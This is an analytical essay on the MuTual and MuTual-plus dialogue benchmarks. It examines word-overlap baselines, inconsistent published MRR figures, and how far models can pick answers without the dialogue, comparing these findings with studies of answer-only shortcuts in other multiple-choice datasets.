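Across the whole dataset, Cui and colleagues measured what share of the words in each reply also occur in its context. It was 9.98% for correct replies and 10.63% for distractors. They took this as a sign that plain text matching would not solve MuTual.

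The equal averages rule out a general tendency for right replies to share more words. But a model chooses among the four candidates within one item, where overlap can still differ widely. Suppose that in half the items the right reply has an overlap of 0.20 and each distractor 0.10, and in the other half these values are swapped. Both averages are 0.15. A program that always picks the reply with the highest overlap gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

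Something similar happens in CICERO, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference* (2022) compares questions with low and high overlap between answers and dialogue. In the low-overlap group, the average overlap is 0.01 for right answers and 0.20 for wrong ones. In the high-overlap group, it is 0.47 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. These large gaps run in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel when the two groups are averaged, leaving 0.24 for right answers and 0.20 for wrong ones.

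A model trained on CICERO got 28.2% of the high-overlap questions completely right and 23.9% of the low-overlap ones. In a second version of the dataset, right and wrong answers in the high-overlap group had nearly equal overlap (0.50 and 0.45), and the model's advantage on that group disappeared. The paper's explanation is that the gap in overlap between right and wrong answers matters more than the overlap of the right ones. The scores differ by only three or four points, which is weak evidence about models but a good reason to measure overlap for each question.

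MuTual's published examples also vary. The next table includes an item from Wang and colleagues in which a shop assistant defends the price of a suit by saying its material comes from Italy.

| Item | Overlap of right reply | Highest overlap of a distractor | Does counting find the right reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.67 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Italian suit | 0.73 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Museum painting | 0.83 | 0.80 | Yes |
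| New York time | 0.75 | 0.79 | No |
| Manchester concert | 0.50 | 0.59 | No |

These five are among ten printed examples, and the same count identifies the right reply in four of the ten. That is compatible with guessing, and the researchers picked the examples to illustrate other points. Still, the suit and the painting show how copying words from the dialogue into distractors can fail to prevent word matching. One distractor repeats the phrase about imported material but changes "Italy" to "France". Another calls the painting a sculpture. In both cases the dialogue contains the true word but not the false one, so the mistake lowers the distractor's overlap. Copying works better when the false reply is made almost entirely from words in the dialogue, as in the question about the scholarship.

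The examples also make it unclear what the 10% figures measure. Every candidate in these five items has an overlap of at least 0.18, and the right replies average 0.70. Ordinary English replies share words like "the" and "you" with almost any 90-word dialogue, so 10% is implausibly low as the average share of a reply's words that occur in the context. Cui and colleagues do not give their formula. Jaccard similarity would fit better, since it is 0.07 for the right reply in the restaurant item and 0.09 for the one in the Manchester item. If they used it, the small difference between right replies and distractors could partly reflect length, because a longer reply gets a higher Jaccard similarity when the same share of its words occurs in the context.

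### The test scores

Running a word-matching program on the items avoids these problems, since the program has to choose within each item. The table lists the original test results. "MC" marks multi-choice scoring, and the last column gives the highest MRR possible given the R@1 and R@2 in the same row.

| Method | R@1 | R@2 | MRR as published | Highest possible MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.542 |
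| TF-IDF | 0.279 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| Dual LSTM | 0.260 | 0.491 | 0.743 | 0.545 |
| SMN | 0.299 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.580 |
| DAM | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.531 |
| GPT-2 | 0.332 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 0.641 |
| BERT | 0.648 | 0.847 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
| BERT-MC | 0.667 | 0.878 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| RoBERTa | 0.713 | 0.892 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| RoBERTa-MC | 0.686 | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.824 |
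| Humans | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Dual LSTM is the pair of recurrent networks from the Ubuntu work. SMN, from *Sequential Matching Network* (2016), and DAM (Deep Attention Matching Network) are later matching networks. The human score comes from three specialists in language processing.

TF-IDF got about 247 of the 886 test items right, and guessing would get about 222. The standard error of a guesser's score is 1.5 percentage points, so TF-IDF is two standard errors above chance. It also scored 27.6% on the development set, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Word matching probably still helps slightly on MuTual, but much less than on Ubuntu, where TF-IDF scored about four times chance with ten candidates.

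### Reciprocal ranks that cannot be right

The last column of the table follows from the definition of MRR. Write a for R@1 and b for R@2. The right candidate comes first on a share a of the items and second on a share b − a. On the remaining 1 − b it comes third or fourth, so it earns at most 1/3 and at least 1/4. The highest possible value is therefore

MRR_max = a + (b − a)/2 + (1 − b)/3 = 1/3 + a/2 + b/6

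and the lowest is

MRR_min = a + (b − a)/2 + (1 − b)/4 = 1/4 + a/2 + b/4

For Dual LSTM, a is 0.260 and b is 0.491, so the MRR must lie between 0.503 and 0.545. The published value is 0.743, which may be a misprint for 0.543, but confirming that would require the original rankings. SMN's 0.595 is also too high, as are the development-set values for SMN and DAM, both 0.575. The random baseline is listed as 0.604 but should be 0.521, as the first section showed.

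These errors change how the methods compare. By published MRR, Dual LSTM ranks just behind BERT and well ahead of GPT-2, even though it chose the right reply only 26.0% of the time and its R@2 is below chance. R@1 is the safer figure because it shows none of these contradictions and is the one people usually quote.

Later papers copied the errors. Wang and colleagues reprint the 0.743, and *IRRGN* (2022) reprints the random 0.604 along with another impossible value, a TF-IDF score of 0.764 on MuTual-plus, the variant with safe responses. A table in *Filling the Gap of Utterance-aware and Speaker-aware Representation for Multi-turn Dialogue* (2020) presents development scores on MuTual-plus as the MuTual scores for SMN, DAM and BERT, so BERT appears with 51.4% instead of 64.8%. Any improvement over BERT calculated from that table is more than 13 points too large.

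Where the published MRR is possible, it can show whether MuTual's annotators copied so much that the candidate *least* like the dialogue became the best guess. TF-IDF ranked the right reply third or fourth on 46.4% of the items. If x is the share on which it came third, then

0.279 + 0.257/2 + x/3 + (0.464 − x)/4 = 0.542

which gives x ≈ 0.22. The right reply therefore came last on about 24% of the items. A program that chose the candidate with the lowest TF-IDF similarity would score about 24%, roughly the same as guessing. The development-set figures give about 25%. So the annotators appear to have removed the usual advantage of similar replies without creating the opposite one.

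### Did the matching networks fail because they cannot reason?

SMN and DAM do little or no better than chance on MuTual, although *Filling the Gap* lists them at 72.6% and 76.7% on ten-candidate Ubuntu items. Cui and colleagues describe a drop of more than 50 points and conclude that text-matching models can't handle reasoning well. By those Ubuntu scores, only DAM drops that far, while SMN drops about 43 points. Both drops are striking because MuTual has fewer candidates to choose from.

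But Ubuntu and MuTual differ in size as well as in their distractors. Ubuntu has a million training pairs. MuTual has 7,088 training items with four candidates each, or about 28,000 pairs, and the matching networks had to learn most of their language from the training data. Cui and colleagues argue that about 10,000 items are enough to train a model of this kind. That may be true of some tasks, but a network with too little data would also be expected to score near chance. To test which explanation is right, one could train the same networks on 7,088 Ubuntu dialogues, or on MuTual with random distractors. If they did well with random distractors and the same amount of data, the written distractors would be the cause of the low scores.

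BERT and RoBERTa score 35 to 41 points above SMN. Cui and colleagues attribute their success mainly to reasoning ability acquired from pretraining on large amounts of text. However, pretraining also teaches a model which words and topics tend to occur together. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on attitude items, and Cui and colleagues suspect that it had learned regular pairings such as "play football" and "excited". A model that relies on such a pairing can choose the right attitude without working out what the speaker feels.

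### Cues that word counting misses

Unlike TF-IDF, RoBERTa can detect that "university" and "enrollment" are related, and this may explain one of its errors. A man wants to rent a flat for two people near the university, and the agent asks what he needs. RoBERTa-MC chose a reply that invites questions about enrollment. The subject of universities is a more likely reason for this choice than shared words, because only three of the reply's 13 words ("you", "do" and "to") occur in the dialogue. Counting shared words would have found the right reply, which offers him a flat.

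Content similarity misled the model in that item, but it could help in others, because some distractors are off topic. Another candidate response for the man looking for a flat describes the two floors of a supermarket, and one for the restaurant's customer is "Goodbye brother! Love you." Cui and colleagues describe all the candidates as relevant to the context, but a model could reject these two by subject alone. If topic ruled out one distractor in every item, guessing among the rest would score 33%, and if it ruled out two, 50%. A baseline that ranked candidates by closeness of meaning, with no training on MuTual, would show how much of BERT's 64.8% this strategy could explain, but Cui and colleagues don't include one.

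The way the items were written could have left another cue in the candidates themselves. Annotators wrote both the right reply and one distractor from the correct exam option, so two of the four candidates may agree on something that the others get wrong. In the New York item, two candidates give the time as 11:00 am, and no other time appears twice. A test-taker who knew how the items were made could pick one of those two without reading the dialogue and be right half the time. The original results suggest that the models made little use of this cue, because multi-choice scoring, which could exploit it, raised BERT's score by only 1.9 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 2.7.

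Even when word overlap doesn't reveal the right answer, a model can often choose it without reading the text. *QuALITY* (2021) has four-option questions about articles of about 5,000 words. The option with the highest word overlap in each question is right 26.6% of the time, almost the same as TF-IDF's score on MuTual. Yet a fine-tuned encoder that saw the question and options, but not the article, got 43.3% right, compared with 55.4% when it also saw extracts from the article. So most of its advantage over guessing did not depend on the article. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since the wording of a question can make one answer more plausible than another. MuTual has no separate question, but RoBERTa still scores well above chance on it without the dialogue.

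RoBERTa scored 73.1% on MuTual dialogues with two turns and 71.2% on the longest ones. Cui and colleagues also infer from this that the items are hard because of the reasoning they require, not because the conversations are long or complex. But a model that relied mostly on the last turn, or only on the candidate responses, would show the same pattern, since extra turns would make no difference to it.

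## Can MuTual be answered without reading the dialogue?

A model can pick the right reply on nearly half of MuTual's items without seeing the dialogue. Cui and colleagues trained RoBERTa on complete items, then tested it on the four candidate replies alone. It scored 43.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. RoBERTa-MC, which compares the four replies with each other, scored 47.7%.

### How much of the score survives

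| Model | With dialogue | Without dialogue | Share of lead over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.3% | 43.7% | 40% |
| RoBERTa-MC | 68.6% | 47.7% | 52% |

With 886 items, both scores without the dialogue are more than 12 standard errors above chance, so luck cannot explain them.

Cui and colleagues emphasize the drop, which they take as a sign that each utterance matters and that the dataset is good. Both models do use the dialogue, since their scores fall by 28 and 21 points without it. But the annotators were supposed to write distractors that only the context could rule out. If they had fully succeeded, a model without the context would have scored 25%.

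The totals don't show how many correct answers depend on the dialogue, because RoBERTa-MC may get some items right without it and wrong with it. RoBERTa-MC must get at least 16.3% of the items right both times (47.7 + 68.6 − 100), and at most 47.7%. So between 24% and 70% of the items it gets right with the dialogue are ones it also gets right without it. Item-by-item results would narrow this range.

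### Shortened and shuffled dialogues

Cui and colleagues also removed only the earliest turns, and accuracy fell as they removed more. About a third of the test dialogues have only two turns, so removing two turns leaves them empty. Removing four empties 62% of the test dialogues. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if the models used only the last turn, so the drop doesn't show that they follow each conversation from the start.

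Shuffling the turns lowered RoBERTa-MC's score by only 3.8 points. The true effect may be slightly larger, because a random shuffle leaves a two-turn dialogue unchanged half the time. About a fifth of the test dialogues would be unchanged, so the drop on the others would be 4.7 points.

A loss this small suggests that RoBERTa-MC treats a dialogue largely as a collection of statements, and that most items can be solved that way. It doesn't mean that the model ignores the dialogue. In the New York item, for example, the time difference is six hours wherever the man mentions it.

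Accuracy also has no clear relationship with the number of turns:

| Turns | Items | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 143 | 65.7% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 115 | 63.5% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 51 | 80.4% | 72.5% |
| 6 or more | 287 | 71.2% | 75.0% |

The paper labels the last group as more than six turns, but the groups add up to all 886 items, so it must include dialogues with exactly six. The five-turn scores are the least reliable, with a standard error of about six points. RoBERTa-MC does best on the longest dialogues, which is odd if longer conversations are harder to reason about. The replies in those items may make the correct answer easier to identify without the dialogue. Scores without the dialogue for the same five groups would test this.

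### Would training without the dialogue raise the score?

The 43.7% and 47.7% probably underestimate how well the replies alone can predict the answer. Both models were trained on items that included the dialogue, so an empty dialogue was unlike anything in their training. When the dialogue made the answer clear, training also did little to teach them weaker cues in the replies. A model trained on the replies alone would have only those cues to learn from. Apart from sampling error, the best possible rule for choosing among the replies would score at least 47.7%.

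Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much such training can add. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with ten options each, where chance is 10%. Without the questions, the model scored 23% when they only prompted it and 41% when they first fine-tuned it on the options.

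Prompting can also make a benchmark look free of shortcuts when it isn't. In HellaSwag, a model chooses how a short passage continues. Other researchers found that prompted models often chose correctly without the passage, so they released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models do this less often. But Chandak and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on the options, scored 93% on GoldenSwag without the passages, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

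RoBERTa had trained on MuTual's replies but never without the dialogue, which places it between the prompted and the fine-tuned Qwen. The gain from training without the dialogue could therefore be smaller than the gain on MMLU-Pro. MuTual also has only 7,088 training items, which may be too few for a model to learn the subtler cues.

### Do two of the replies give each other away?

One possible cause of these scores is that the right reply and one distractor both come from the correct exam option. If a model can identify this pair because the two replies agree, guessing between them will be right half the time. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis.

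In the restaurant item, the exam question was evidently about how the speakers are related. Reply A thanks someone for a compliment about the restaurant, and reply B apologizes that they are not having a good time. Restaurant staff might say either to a customer. In C the man is speaking to a brother, and in D to someone he calls "honey". A test-taker who notices that only the relationship between staff and customer occurs twice can narrow the choice to A and B. Choosing between those two requires reading the dialogue to find out whether the woman enjoyed her dinner.

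But a test-taker could also see two pairs here, since people say things like C and D to their families. The pair is clearer in four of the paper's other examples. The paper doesn't identify which distractor came from the correct option in these items, so the pairings below are inferred from the wording.

| Item | Right reply | Distractor that seems to match it | The other two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
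| Flat to rent | Offers a flat | Says three flats would suit the man | Enrollment; a supermarket |
| Nervous singer | Imagines how nervous the singer was | Asks why the singer was so nervous | Happy; disappointed |
| Concert tickets | $4.50 for each ticket | $4.50 in total | A $9 refund; $2 more |
| New York time | 11:00 am | 11:00 am, but seven hours behind | 11:00 pm; 5:00 pm |

In other examples the pair is hard to find. In one, a woman tells a man that he is in a non-smoking area, and the right reply is that he will move to the smoking area. The matching distractor is probably the one that complains about another customer's smoking, but nothing in the right reply indicates that the man is in a restaurant.

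Intelligence tests can have a similar weakness. *Convergence principles* gives three rules for deducing the right answer from the options alone, applies them to two tests and reports an experiment that supports the idea. In an invented example, the options are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle. "Red" and "circle" each occur twice, and only the red circle has both features. This pattern arises when a test writer makes distractors by changing one feature of the right answer at a time.

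The New York item comes close to this. One distractor contains every word of the right reply, and another contains every word except "am". A test-taker who chose the most typical candidate would be right, so finding the pair does not always leave a 50% guess.

Agreement between options can also be a sign that they are wrong. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a misconception. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains that many of TruthfulQA's reference answers were paraphrases of each other, so one could do well by choosing the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the benchmark with the questions hidden. If the hypothesis is right, agreement favors a reply in MuTual, and a model would have to learn this from the training items.

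Language models can detect this kind of clue. To check whether models' written reasoning reflected their choices, Balepur and colleagues duplicated the correct option in some science questions and hid the questions. In one case, the options were "a proton", "a neutron" and, twice, "an electron". The model wrote that the repetition might mean the electron was the intended answer, and chose it.

Evidence from MuTual itself suggests that pairs explain only a small part of the scores. RoBERTa scores each candidate separately, so it cannot use pairs, but it still reached 43.7% without the dialogue. That score must come from cues within single replies, such as "Goodbye brother! Love you.", which would be an unlikely next line in most conversations. RoBERTa-MC, which can compare candidates, scored four points higher, but this difference is less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated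 as independent.

RoBERTa-MC would also have to find the pair implausibly often for pairs to explain its whole score. If it found the pair on a share p of the items and guessed among all four replies on the rest, it would score

0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.25p

A score of 47.7% requires identifying the pair in 91% of items (p = 0.91), but the pair is easy to see in only about half of the printed examples. In the flat and New York items, RoBERTa-MC chose a reply outside the pair even when it had the dialogue.

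A later model, IRRGN, has a component that compares the candidates before and after the model processes the dialogue. Its designers reasoned that people first look at how the options differ, for instance in the relationship they imply between the speakers. Removing the component lowered the model's development-set score from 93.1% to 91.7%, a difference of about 12 items. This fits the pair hypothesis, but comparing candidates could help for many other reasons.

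### Other exam-based datasets

MuTual is not unusual among datasets made from exams. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on several of them after removing the passages, the questions or both. These included DREAM, which pairs dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners with three-option questions, and RACE, which comes from English reading exams for Chinese students.

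| Dataset | Chance | Complete items | No passage | No passage or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 41.9% | 41.5% |
| RACE, middle school | 25.0% | 75.6% | 48.1% | 41.9% |
| RACE, high school | 25.0% | 64.7% | 51.5% | 45.3% |

Si and colleagues say BERT achieved these results without reading the missing text. But they also say they left the test set unmodified, so the passages may have been present at test time. Strictly, the table shows what BERT could learn from the options, not how it answers when it sees only the options.

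The cue was not simply length. Always choosing the longest option scores 34.3% on DREAM and 29.2% on the high-school part of RACE.

DREAM is the closest of these datasets to MuTual, since both use dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners, but its options seem to give away less. If a model can identify the answer to some items and guesses the rest, BERT's 41.5% on DREAM means that it could identify 12% of the answers, while the two RoBERTa scores on MuTual mean 25% and 30%. MuTual's annotators may have added cues when they turned exam options into replies. However, RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, and the two studies trained and tested their models differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

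Si and colleagues also tested how BERT uses the dialogue when it has one. They replaced each wrong option with a sentence from the dialogue whose words had been shuffled. A person would easily reject these options, but BERT's score on DREAM fell to 30.6%, slightly below chance. This suggests that much of BERT's gain from the dialogue on DREAM came from word matching. That may not be true of the 21 to 28 points that the dialogue adds on MuTual, where shared words barely help.

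Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) split the *ReClor* test set in two using models that saw only the answer options. ReClor has 6,138 logic questions, mostly from actual admission exams for business and law schools. They trained five kinds of model on the options alone, four times each with different random seeds. A test item went into the EASY set if all four versions of any one kind got it right. That put 440 of the 1,000 test items in the EASY set and the other 560 in the HARD set. Someone guessing at random would get only about four of the 1,000 items right four times in a row.

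| Test-taker | All items | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT, complete items | 45.4% | 73.0% | 23.8% |
| RoBERTa, complete items | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa, complete items, trained on RACE first | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, had the passage and question but did no better than chance on the HARD items. Its total of 45.4% need not reflect any ability to reason, since a model that used only the options would score about the same. RoBERTa scored 17.5 points higher on the HARD items and 6 points higher on the EASY ones when it had the passage and question. The students found the EASY items no easier than the others, but their scores are rough because only ten students took part, with ten items each.

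The split lowers scores on the HARD set. That set excludes items whose right answer can be reliably identified from the options alone, so a model that relies partly on the options will do worse there than its reasoning alone would allow. RoBERTa's 40.0% is therefore not a pure measure of logical ability either.

### Being able to ignore the context

A high score without the context shows that a model could do well by ignoring it, but not that a model given the context does ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) examined whether models do so in natural language inference, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On the SNLI dataset, RoBERTa scored 70% when it saw only the hypothesis and 91% when it also saw the premise.

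They chose items that a simple model could solve through such cues and rewrote the premise so that the answer changed. In one item, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is false. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer to both versions and get the new one wrong.

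RoBERTa got about 73% of 300 such SNLI items right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. So it usually followed the premise, even though its training data had rewarded ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on items whose answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that some models rely on cues in part of the input even when they have all of it, depending on the task and dataset.

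The drop that Cui and colleagues measured shows that RoBERTa makes some use of MuTual's dialogues. But it doesn't show what RoBERTa does when the dialogue and the cues in the replies point to different answers. One could test this by keeping the four replies and rewriting the dialogue so that a different reply becomes correct.

### Large language models without the question

Prompted language models can also choose well from the options alone, without training on the benchmark. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2 on HellaSwag, the science questions of ARC and the academic questions of MMLU, using prompts with 5 to 25 worked examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly above a baseline that always gives the most common answer letter. The highest score was Llama 2's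 58.5% on HellaSwag.

HellaSwag has human-written right answers and machine-written distractors, so a difference in style may reveal the answer. MuTual should not have this particular cue, because the same annotators wrote both its right answers and its distractors.

Balepur and colleagues then looked for explanations, one of which was that the models had memorized the test items. To test this, they gave models the question with four empty options, or with the right answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and almost no models beat the baseline.

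The models also judged each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seem to have gained something from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with separate judgments. RoBERTa's results on MuTual fall between these two patterns, since it could get most of its success from single replies and perhaps a little more from comparing them.

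In a third experiment, the models first wrote a question that would fit the options and then answered it. They did about as well on ARC and MMLU as when they chose directly. In 42% of the 43 examined cases where Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option, its question meant the same as the hidden one.

In later work on reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, and all scored well above chance without the questions. Reasoning before answering improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, a few models scored about as well without the question as with it when they didn't reason first, but reasoning widened the gap between the two scores.

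These models often reconstructed the question as well. On MMLU, their reconstructions matched the original in 77% of the cases they got right and 13% of those they got wrong, similar to the figures for ARC. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, since working out the question from the options and then answering it takes knowledge and inference. Models also recalled facts about the options and ruled out false ones, as students do when they make an informed guess. On ARC, traces that relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, were more likely to end in a wrong answer. A trace may not describe how a model chose its answer, though these traces passed several checks.

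This is a good defense of the models but a weaker one of the benchmarks. A student who reconstructs a science question from the options and answers it has shown some scientific knowledge, which is what the question is meant to test. MuTual is meant to test whether a model can draw conclusions from what two people have said. A model that chooses the right reply without seeing their conversation may have reasoned well, but it hasn't shown that it can do this.

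A model could also reconstruct only part of a dialogue from MuTual's replies. In the restaurant item, it could infer that the conversation follows a meal at a restaurant, but not whether the customer liked the food. At best, it could estimate whether customers are more often happy or unhappy. In individual scoring, RoBERTa could not have reconstructed the dialogue by comparing the four replies, because it scored each reply separately.

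## What does MuTual-plus measure, and what do its lower scores mean?

MuTual-plus tests whether a model can recognize when none of the ordinary replies fits the conversation. Most models score lower on it than on MuTual, but the drop doesn't show that they understand the dialogues less well. A model that ranked the ordinary replies exactly as before would still lose points if it misjudged when to ask the other speaker to repeat something.

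In each MuTual item, Cui and colleagues replaced one of the four candidates, picked at random, with a safe response such as "Could you repeat that?" The safe response is correct only if it replaced the right reply; otherwise the original right reply is still correct. In the restaurant item, asking the woman to repeat herself is wrong if it replaced "Goodbye brother! Love you." but right if it replaced the thanks for her compliment. They wanted to imitate a chatbot that picks its replies from a limited pool, which sometimes contains nothing suitable.

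The other three candidates keep their wording, so they share as many words with the dialogue as before. TF-IDF scores 27.8% on MuTual-plus and 27.9% on MuTual. MuTual-plus is therefore not a stricter test of word matching.

In one test item, from a copy on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, a man asks when to arrive at a dinner party. A woman tells him to come on time or slightly late, but not early, and he worries that the dinner will get cold. Two candidate replies tell him that he can come early, a third is "On time or a few minutes late is OK", and the fourth is the safe response, which asks him to repeat himself. The safe response is wrong here because the right reply, the third, is still among the candidates.

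Another item on Hugging Face is harder to judge. A woman asks whether she is on the right subway for Chinatown. A man tells her to get off at Brown Street, walk along Green Street and turn into Canal Street to find it. In the four candidate replies, she says that she is looking for the hotel on Brown Street, says that she will like the restaurants on Green Street, says that the restaurant on Canal Street is her favorite, or asks him to repeat what he said.

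None of the three ordinary replies sounds natural coming from her, so the safe response is probably correct. But MuTual's annotators wrote two candidates from the correct exam option, presumably Canal Street, and the only one left could be the original right reply. In MuTual, a test-taker could compare the two and pick the better one, whereas in MuTual-plus they have to decide whether the remaining one is good enough.

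### How far can a model get without judging the safe response?

Cui and colleagues don't report how many items lost their right reply, but a random choice among four candidates would remove it about a quarter of the time. The test set can't be used to check this, because its answer fields are blank in the Hugging Face copy. The dinner-party item contradicts the Hugging Face loading script, which describes MuTual-plus as replacing the "positive responses". If that description were right, the safe response would be correct in every item.

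If p is the share of items that lost their right reply, two simple rules score

always choose the safe response: p

never choose it, and guess among the other three: (1 − p)/3

With p = 1/4, both rules score 25%, the same as guessing among all four candidates. A model that never chose the safe response but was otherwise perfect would score 75%.

The MuTual results also make it possible to estimate what a real model would score if it never chose the safe response. Let a be its R@1 on MuTual and b its R@2. After a random distractor disappears, the right reply comes first among the ordinary candidates if it was already first, or if it was second and the distractor above it is the one that disappeared, which happens a third of the time. This applies to three quarters of the items, so the model would score

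¾ × [a + (b − a)/3] = (2a + b)/4

A model that ranked ordinary replies the same way, but chose the safe response exactly when it was correct, would score 25 points higher. The last two columns of this table show these estimates, and the others show Cui and colleagues' test results.

| Model | MuTual | MuTual-plus | If it never chose the safe response | If it always judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
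| TF-IDF | 27.9% | 27.8% | 27.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 31.6% | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 39.2% | 22.6% | 36.4% | 61.4% |
| BERT | 64.8% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| BERT-MC | 66.7% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 71.3% | 62.6% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| RoBERTa-MC | 68.6% | 64.3% | 56.5% | 81.5% |
| Humans | 93.8% | 93.0% | 71.2% | 96.2% |

If RoBERTa had ignored the safe response and ranked the other replies as before, its score would have fallen from 71.3% to about 58%. If it had judged the safe response perfectly, it would have scored higher on MuTual-plus than on MuTual, because the safe response replaces a distractor in most items. Its actual score is 4.7 points above the 58% estimate, about a fifth of the 25 points it could have gained by judging the safe response perfectly. RoBERTa-MC gained almost a third of the 25 points, and people gained most of them.

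These estimates are rough. Each score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and the models trained on MuTual-plus had fewer ordinary correct replies to learn from than those trained on MuTual. BERT's result is also doubtful because its R@1, R@2 and MRR are identical on the development and test sets, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

DAM scored higher on MuTual-plus than on MuTual (27.2% compared with 24.1%, both close to chance), although Cui and colleagues write that all models do worse on MuTual-plus. Their claim that multi-choice scoring is significantly better than individual scoring holds for BERT, but RoBERTa-MC leads RoBERTa by only 1.7 points on the test set and trails it by 0.1 points on the development set.

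There is still good reason to expect multi-choice scoring to help. Whether "Could you repeat that?" is correct depends entirely on the other candidates, but a model with individual scoring scores this safe response without the others as input. If such a model learns to output the probability that a candidate is right, its optimal score for any safe response is 0.25, whatever the dialogue. It then succeeds if it scores right replies above 0.25 and, where the right reply is missing, all three distractors below 0.25, whereas on MuTual it only had to score the right reply highest.

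### Models that choose the safe response too often

Cui and colleagues also tested models trained on MuTual, whose training items contain no safe responses. On MuTual-plus, RoBERTa scored 55.8% and RoBERTa-MC 40.2%. Yet RoBERTa-MC's R@2 was 84.5%, the same as when it was trained on MuTual-plus. The MuTual-trained RoBERTa-MC ranked the right answer second on 44.3% of MuTual-plus items, compared with 20.1% of MuTual items.

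The likely explanation is that RoBERTa-MC often put the safe response first and the right reply second. This is an inference, since Cui and colleagues did not publish the rankings. Suppose the model put the safe response first equally often whether or not it was correct. To get an R@1 of 40.2%, it must have done so on about 52% of items. If instead it always put the safe response first when that was correct, it must also have done so on about 73% of the items that still had their right reply. This second assumption would give an R@2 between 82% and 85%, which fits the published figure. For RoBERTa, the first assumption gives about 7% and the second about 47%.

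The MuTual distractors that these models had learned to reject usually get something about the dialogue wrong. A safe response, such as a request to repeat something, contradicts nothing and fits almost anywhere in a conversation. In MuTual-plus, it is wrong whenever a more informative reply is available, but a model trained only on MuTual had no chance to learn this rule. The 40.2% score is therefore poor evidence about how well RoBERTa-MC reasons.

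Fine-tuned GPT-2 seems to have chosen the safe response almost every time, even though it had seen safe responses in training. A model that had GPT-2's MuTual scores and always ranked the safe response first would get an R@1 of about 25% and an R@2 of about 61.4%. GPT-2 actually scored 22.6% and 61.1%. If this explanation is right, the safe response is correct in about 23% of the test items, close to the expected quarter.

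The way Cui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 could easily produce this result. They trained it only on contexts with their correct replies, so no training example showed a safe response as a wrong answer. About a quarter of those correct replies were safe responses. If the list held 20 phrases (the true number is unpublished), each would make up about one in 80 correct replies, while most ordinary replies would occur only once. Since GPT-2 ranks replies by probability, it would usually pick the safe response even if it had learned these frequencies perfectly.

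GPT-2 scored 31.6% on MuTual-plus without fine-tuning, almost exactly the estimate for a model that never chooses the safe response. Fine-tuning raised its MuTual score by six points but lowered its MuTual-plus score by nine.

### Can a model memorize the safe responses?

A trained model can probably identify the safe response from its wording alone. Besides "Could you repeat that?", the released test items include "Please could you tell me again?" and a request that begins "Just a minute!"

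A model that memorized the whole list of safe responses could always or never choose the safe response, but either rule scores 25%. To do better, it needs information about the other candidates. The more serious problem is that a model might learn when to choose these particular phrases but fail to apply the rule to a new one, such as "Sorry, what was that?" Testing trained models with new phrases would reveal this.

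MuTual-plus leaves other shortcuts in place. Suppose the right reply and one distractor form a recognizable pair, as suggested in the previous section. In half the items, the safe response replaces one of the other two candidates, so the pair remains. In the other half, it replaces a member of the pair, and the safe response is correct in half of those items. A test-taker who guesses between the pair when it remains and chooses the safe response when it doesn't would score 50%, the same as guessing between the pair on MuTual.

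### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made a similar replacement in general question-answering benchmarks, changing the correct option in every question to "None of the other answers". They argue that this separates reasoning from memorization, because the new correct option is unrelated to the question in wording or subject. A model has to reject every other option to choose it.

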